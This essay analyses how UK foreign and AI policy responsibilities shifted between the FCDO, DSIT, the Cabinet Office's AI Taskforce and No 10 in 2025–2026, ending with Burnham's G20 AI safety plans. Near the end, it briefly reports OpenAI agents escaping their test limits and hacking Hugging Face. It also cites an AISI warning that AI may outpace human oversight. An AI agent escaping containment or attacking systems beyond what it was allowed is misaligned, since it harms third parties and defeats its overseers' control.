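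In RUSI's *From SINners to SaiNTs*, Ian Wiggins asked whether the relaunch was a real change or just a new name. He thought it was "a bit of both", since the officers had always worked on technology and the old name had left it out. He was more worried about whether they were equipped to deal with two problems. Companies now controlled technologies that governments wanted to make agreements about. Almost any technology could also have a military use, so officers would be caught between ministers who wanted new partnerships and export controls that forbade them. The new name did not help with either problem, and Wiggins wanted the government to look at the underlying laws.

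The FCDO then faced job cuts. Sir Oliver Robbins had become its most senior official in January 2025 (FCDO, *Our governance*, 2025), and his restructuring plan, FCDO2030, aimed to cut the wage bill by 25 to 30 per cent. Taylor (2026) reported in *The Foreign Office Is Leaderless Amid A Restructuring* that the number of directorates in London would fall from 43 to 34. In what Robbins called the worst case, 1,885 of 8,152 UK-based staff would lose their jobs. Starmer's government sacked Robbins in April 2026 over the security vetting of Peter Mandelson, and the FCDO still had no permanent replacement in July.

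Staff in Britain were to bear most of the cuts, so the science officers abroad were not the first target, although insiders told Taylor they expected overseas losses to follow. The more immediate danger was that London would lose the teams that should read the officers' reports, leaving a report on AI policy in Seoul, for example, of little use. Hannah Keenan of the Institute for Government asked how the department would keep specific skills, and an official told Taylor that every directorate had to "take a hit".

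### Lammy in Singapore

Lammy made the FCDO's most ambitious statement on AI in this period in Singapore in July 2025, a year after he became Foreign Secretary. In *Foreign Secretary Speech*, he said that foreign ministers hardly discussed AI, even though it would change how power is distributed between countries and how they exercise it. He wanted to bring AI "to the centre of the FCDO's policy machine".

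He mostly meant that diplomats should use it. He asked his audience to imagine an AI-powered unit inside a foreign ministry that would track troop movements, energy flows and online narratives together, model how a crisis in one region might spread, and probe the ministry's own policies for weaknesses. He said briefings, memos and long debates over drafting were too slow. He pointed to an American project that simulates political developments, Estonian work on detecting disinformation, and Singapore's use of data to spot risks to its supply chains. The government was spending £290 million on reforming the FCDO, including on new technology.

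The diplomatic proposals were less substantial. Lammy called for Britain and Singapore to align standards, share tools and develop models together. He planned to discuss AI with Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, as a matter of security as well as regulation. He also mentioned an existing agreement, the Technology Security Initiative that Britain and India reached in July 2024. However, the two countries' national security advisers coordinate it, and Britain's works from the Cabinet Office rather than the FCDO.

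The speech is good evidence of what Lammy wanted from his officials but weak evidence of a change in who made AI policy, since he did not claim any of DSIT's responsibilities. He had left the department two months later.

### Paris, Delhi and the House of Lords

Britain's most controversial decision on international AI policy in these years was not to sign the declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. The United States did not sign either, but about 60 countries did, including China and India.

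Starmer did not attend the summit, and the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, represented Britain. The Prime Minister's spokesman said that Britain refused to sign the text because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. He denied that the decision was meant to please Washington. The government did not publish an account of how it reached the decision, but most likely DSIT advised and No 10 decided. That same week Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), which fits the objection about national security. The FCDO, which manages relations with France, had to deal with the host's disappointment.

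A year later the summit moved to Delhi. Lammy attended as Deputy Prime Minister, alongside DSIT's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who appears in a photograph from 19 February in Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The two main British representatives therefore came from outside the FCDO, although Lammy had been Foreign Secretary until five months before. Malhotra had seemed well placed to lead because her brief covered both the Indo-Pacific and AI.

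The House of Lords discussed the global governance of AI on 23 June 2026, the day after Starmer announced his resignation. A DSIT minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered for the government. According to the Lords record, peers asked her about several matters that belong as much to foreign policy as to technology:

- Lord Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. Lloyd described the convention as flexible and did not give a date.
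- Lord Markham asked what the government had discussed with other countries after the United States restricted foreigners' access to some advanced models. She talked about British AI hardware and investment.
- Lord Brooke suggested that any agreement depended on China and on an American government that would rather win than regulate. She replied with a list of domestic projects.

Lloyd named the G7, the UN, the summits and AISI as Britain's means of influence. She did not mention the FCDO, and no peer asked about it. This was normal, but a diplomat would have had to say something about the United States and China.

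### Cooper's essay

Cooper gave part of the missing answer two weeks later in *Britain’s place in the new world order*, an essay for Chatham House that listed technological change alongside war, economic coercion and climate change as threats to Britain (Cooper, 2026). She wrote that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). Governments had agreed rules on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima, and she argued that they could not wait for an equivalent disaster before agreeing rules on AI.

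Cooper wanted Britain to use its "convening power" to bring the United States, China and other leading AI countries together to agree on safety principles, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* reported. She thought Britain could build on Bletchley. She told the Guardian that AI would become the dominant foreign policy issue of the next two years.

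Two recent warnings gave her some support. A UN panel had just said that outcomes could be catastrophic if risk management did not keep up with the technology, and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had said that AI-powered cyber-attacks could be months away, according to Bernama's *UK's Cooper*. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing as a guide to what diplomats should do, because governments owned the bombs they negotiated over, while private companies own the most advanced AI models. Wiggins had raised the same difficulty about the science network.

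The essay arguably reflected a larger role for the FCDO. Cooper was asking for an agreement between rival powers, and negotiating such agreements is a foreign ministry's job. DSIT could test AI models, but the UK's ambassador in Beijing worked for the FCDO. The FCDO also had a minister whose listed responsibilities included AI, which it had not had under Lammy.

The case against is stronger. A larger role would normally come with something to negotiate, people to do it, or a decision that the FCDO should lead. The press reports of the essay do not mention any of these. When Cooper wrote it, the Prime Minister had already resigned, and her department was cutting staff and had no permanent head. The convening power she invoked rested largely on DSIT's work. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, praised AISI but not embassies. They called AISI the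 "anchor" of Britain's influence and wrote that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models and had brought together over 100 experts for the International AI Safety Report.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July and made Cooper his Health Secretary, as the Labour Party's *Cabinet* page shows. Ed Miliband took over the FCDO the same day. The page *Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* lists intelligence policy, honours and EU strategy among his responsibilities, but not AI.

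Cooper's essay therefore mainly added emphasis, and within a fortnight she lost the office that gave it authority. The junior minister's responsibility for "global tech and AI" lasted longer, passing from Malhotra to Uma Kumaran. The page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State* lists it between the polar regions and violence against women and girls.

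## AI policy moves to the Cabinet Office, July to December 2026

Burnham abolished DSIT, which was less than three and a half years old, within two days of becoming Prime Minister. He divided its work between the Cabinet Office, the business department and the culture department, whose name again includes "Digital". The table is based on the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July 2026.

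| Work | Previous owner | New owner |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, through a new AI Taskforce |
| Use of AI across the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) |
| Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
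| Digital identity policy | Cabinet Office | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Screening foreign investment for security risks | Cabinet Office | DBIST |

Burnham also created the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC). It houses No 10, the core of the Cabinet Office, the AI Taskforce and "No 10 North", a unit for devolution and regional growth.

The fact sheet does not mention the FCDO or specify who would take over international AI policy or DSIT's half of the Science and Technology Network. It justifies the changes almost entirely in terms of growth and public services at home. Peers asked an urgent question about the consequences for AI and science, which Saran (2026) reported the same day in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

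### The AI Taskforce

The Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and carries it out. The chain of command is rather complicated, as the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) shows:

- Lord Vallance, previously the science minister, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister.
- Kanishka Narayan, previously DSIT's AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet.
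- The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, who as Cabinet Secretary is the country's most senior civil servant.
- It sits in the OPMC with Louise Haigh, whom *Ministerial appointments* lists as First Secretary of State and Minister for the Cabinet Office.

Ollie Ilott became the director general in charge of the unit in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Vallance can take a disagreement to the Prime Minister without going through Narayan, the minister who leads the unit. That may not matter while the two get on, but it leaves some doubt for foreign governments about who has the final say.

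Ministers modelled the AI Taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which showed what a small team with the Prime Minister's backing could do. Vallance is well known for his part in that earlier team. It had one task, and its success was easy to judge, whereas the AI Taskforce has to raise growth, improve public services and spread the use of AI through government. The July press release does not list negotiating with other countries among the AI Taskforce's tasks.

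The Prime Minister also had a personal adviser on AI, Jade Leung, who was AISI's chief technology officer. She gave up both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser. The government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course". In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan credited her with securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine, so an adviser in No 10 had apparently done work that an outsider might have expected the FCDO to do.

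### Where DSIT's international work went

MPs had trouble finding out where DSIT's staff were going. Two weeks after the fact sheet, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, complained that the distribution of teams had been reported in the press but "remains unconfirmed" by ministers (Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026)). On 8 September, the ministers in charge of the three receiving departments wrote to the committee about the changes (Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026)).

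If Whitehall followed its usual practice, the officials who handled international AI policy moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy. Most of the government's statements about AI and other countries since July have come from No 10, the Cabinet Office or AISI. DSIT's share of the science network probably went to DBIST with the rest of science and innovation, though this is less certain because the network also reports on AI. If both guesses are right, the FCDO now has two partner departments instead of one. A science officer in Seoul, for example, would report on semiconductors to one department and on AI safety to the other.

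Narayan is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and DBIST, and Onwurah addressed him as such when she wrote to him on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). He has no post in the FCDO. For relations with the European Union, by contrast, the government has a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the FCDO, Hamish Falconer, who gave evidence to MPs on 24 November alongside a director from each department (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Work of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). Burnham could have given the FCDO a similar share in AI policy.

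### Burnham at the United Nations

In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September, Burnham promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argued that Britain was unusually well placed to do this because it was America's closest ally, a friend of the EU and a country that works with China, India and Brazil.

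President Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, though he gave no details. China may not regard the UK as an honest broker on AI while the UK is building AI defences with the United States. Diplomats routinely deal with this kind of suspicion, and easing it would take more than one speech.

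In *PM speech at UNGA* (2026), Burnham also asked "our security chiefs" to begin work on a National Centre for Information Defence, which would detect hostile states' disinformation, identify who was behind it and disrupt it. He warned that AI would multiply the threat. The FCDO already had a directorate for hybrid threats, so the new centre will either depend on it or compete with it.

No 10 presented all this as the Prime Minister's own work in its announcement, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The full title also celebrates the firing of an American torpedo from a British undersea drone. The press had reported the G20 plan before he spoke, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, attributed the story to Politico.

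### The FCDO's two answers

On 11 September, Lord Goldsmith asked the government what discussions it was holding with other countries about regulating superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Questions in the House of Lords go to the government as a whole, which chooses who replies. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the FCDO on 28 September, in written answer HL3440. In June, a DSIT minister had answered the peers' questions about global AI governance.

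Goldsmith had asked about rules, but Wood did not describe any discussions about regulation. He said that AI brought opportunities and serious risks, and that existing British regulators dealt with most AI systems at the point of use. On international work, he mainly cited AISI, which shares information with similar bodies abroad about what the most advanced models can do. He added that Britain chairs the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the EU and France. These contacts are useful, but they are between technical bodies that test models. Wood also did not mention the G20 plan, which the Prime Minister had announced at the UN six days earlier.

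The FCDO's second answer was more up to date but gave little more information. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked which aspects of AI security Britain would prioritise at the G20, and suggested three: the security of AI systems themselves, the use of AI in cyber-attacks, and the protection of critical infrastructure. Chris Elmore, an FCDO minister, replied in writing on 27 November. He cited the Prime Minister's UN speech, did not choose among the three, and said full details would follow the G20 summit in Miami.

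No 10 published a good many of those details three days later.

### "A line in the sand"

Narayan had first hinted at AISI's part in the G20 plan on 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London. He said that Britain could not isolate itself from AI models that developers distribute openly across borders, so AISI would play a significant part in building a shared understanding of technical standards. It would publish its first thoughts that afternoon, he said. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when laws to protect child workers achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, but unlike the inspectors it depends largely on companies' cooperation.

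Most of what he announced that day was domestic. His statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covered the government's cyber defences, a specialist team to respond when AI agents cause serious incidents, and possible changes to a cyber security bill.

Burnham went much further on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Three days earlier, attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which took services offline as a precaution. Burnham told the MPs there was no evidence so far that personal data had been taken (Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026)).

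He then read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. AI companies were using AI to build their next models, it said, and "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. According to the transcript that Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published, the Prime Minister said he was drawing a line in the sand: humans had to remain in control. He proposed four principles:

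1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check that developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. AISI would publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The announcement does not name the committee's other members or mention the FCDO.

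Burnham no longer spoke of a single set of global standards, as he had in September. He told the MPs that Britain did not have "a monopoly on the wisdom", and described the four principles as the start of a conversation about "guardrails", which he said was President Trump's word. Someone had evidently considered how to keep the Americans involved, but the transcript does not show whether that advice came from the embassy in Washington, the Taskforce or No 10. Burnham said only that he had taken considerable advice, and mentioned AISI, other leaders and the AI companies. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and planned to call OpenAI's.

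### Miliband's department

Ed Miliband has said less about AI than the Prime Minister has. In his speech of 28 September, he named AI and the climate crisis as new threats to a world order that needed rebuilding. *Ed Miliband addresses party conference for first time as Foreign Secretary* (2026), LabourList's article with the text of the speech, listed action on AI among his priorities, along with support for Ukraine and closer ties with the EU. Cooper had made AI the subject of an essay and an interview. Miliband's years of climate negotiations might help him bring reluctant powers to an agreement on AI, but it was Burnham who launched the G20 initiative.

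Below him, several ministers share responsibility for AI. Kumaran has "global tech and AI" in her brief, but Wood and Elmore signed the two answers. A Lords minister had to answer Goldsmith, so Wood's signature is little evidence of who leads on AI. Elmore's suggests that the FCDO treated Collins's question as one about the G20 rather than about technology. Stephen Doughty stayed on as minister for the Overseas Territories (MercoPress' *Stephen Doughty confirmed as Minister of State for Overseas Territories* (2026)) and still answers questions on national security. Kirsty McNeill is responsible for development and Africa, so she probably oversees the aid programme for African AI researchers. She told MPs that she would continue the department's move "from grants to expertise" (International Development Committee's *The work of the Minister for International Development* (2026)).

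The reorganisation also came while the FCDO had only an interim head, which left it without a permanent top official to argue for a share of DSIT's work. Lindy Cameron, a former chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, took over on 19 October. That day, Doughty answered a question about whether the FCDO's restructuring matched the National Security Strategy. In UK Parliament's *National Security* (2026), he promised better strategic planning and more "organisational agility", but did not mention AI or technology.

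Public statements suggest that, for the G20, the Prime Minister sets the aims, AISI works on the standards, and the FCDO answers MPs' questions about the presidency. A G20 presidency also requires a year of meetings between ministers and officials in the host country, and constant contact with the other members' governments. The embassies will very probably do much of that work. The Prime Minister's sherpa normally directs the preparations for the summit itself, so No 10 again makes the decisions.

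### For and against control from the centre

The events of late November are a good argument for the new arrangement. AISI wrote to the Prime Minister on a Sunday, and he changed the government's public position the next day. Under the old system, the warning would probably have gone through DSIT and its Secretary of State, and then to other departments for comment. The G20 also brings together national leaders, and the head of an AI company will take a call from a Prime Minister sooner than one from a junior minister. Funding has also followed the move, with the Budget providing another £500 million for testing advanced AI and for cyber defence while the FCDO was cutting staff.

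Onwurah's main objection, made on 3 August, was that the departments inheriting DSIT's responsibilities "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need" (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). This concern applies even more to a Prime Minister. In December alone, Burnham was due to publish a ten-year plan for the country, set out the next steps in Britain's relationship with the EU and prepare for Miami. He has paid attention to AI since September because of repeated urgent events, but negotiations over a compact could last all of 2027, including months without such events.

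The move to the centre has not settled the government's position on AI regulation, either. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, an openDemocracy article of 8 October, wrote that the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far rules should go. Her best example is Narayan, who said at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced language models. He saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Two weeks later, at Imperial College, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever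 necessary".

This is better evidence of an unsettled policy than of a quarrel between ministers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan in September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter about it the week before, but had published an article in the Times. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The uncertainty matters abroad because other G20 members will want to know which of the four principles Britain has made binding on companies at home. So far Britain has relied mostly on companies cooperating voluntarily. Onwurah asked in her September letter whether that was still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

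She also raised the position of Matt Clifford, who had negotiated for Sunak before Bletchley. He had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic and planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Onwurah called a clear conflict of interest. His move illustrates a risk of running AI diplomacy through short appointments at the centre of government, because people who learn how the government negotiates with AI companies may soon work for one. Diplomats also leave for the private sector, but most spend far longer in government first.

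Parliament has found AI policy harder to follow since DSIT closed. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) announced a hearing on DSIT's abolition for 15 September. By then the Commons was reducing the committee's remit to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Byrne's committee, which shadows DBIST, published a report on AI safety in November, but the Taskforce and AISI belong to the Cabinet Office. The Foreign Affairs Committee can question Miliband about the G20, though he may have to answer, as FCDO officials did in 2022, that another part of government is responsible for the policy.
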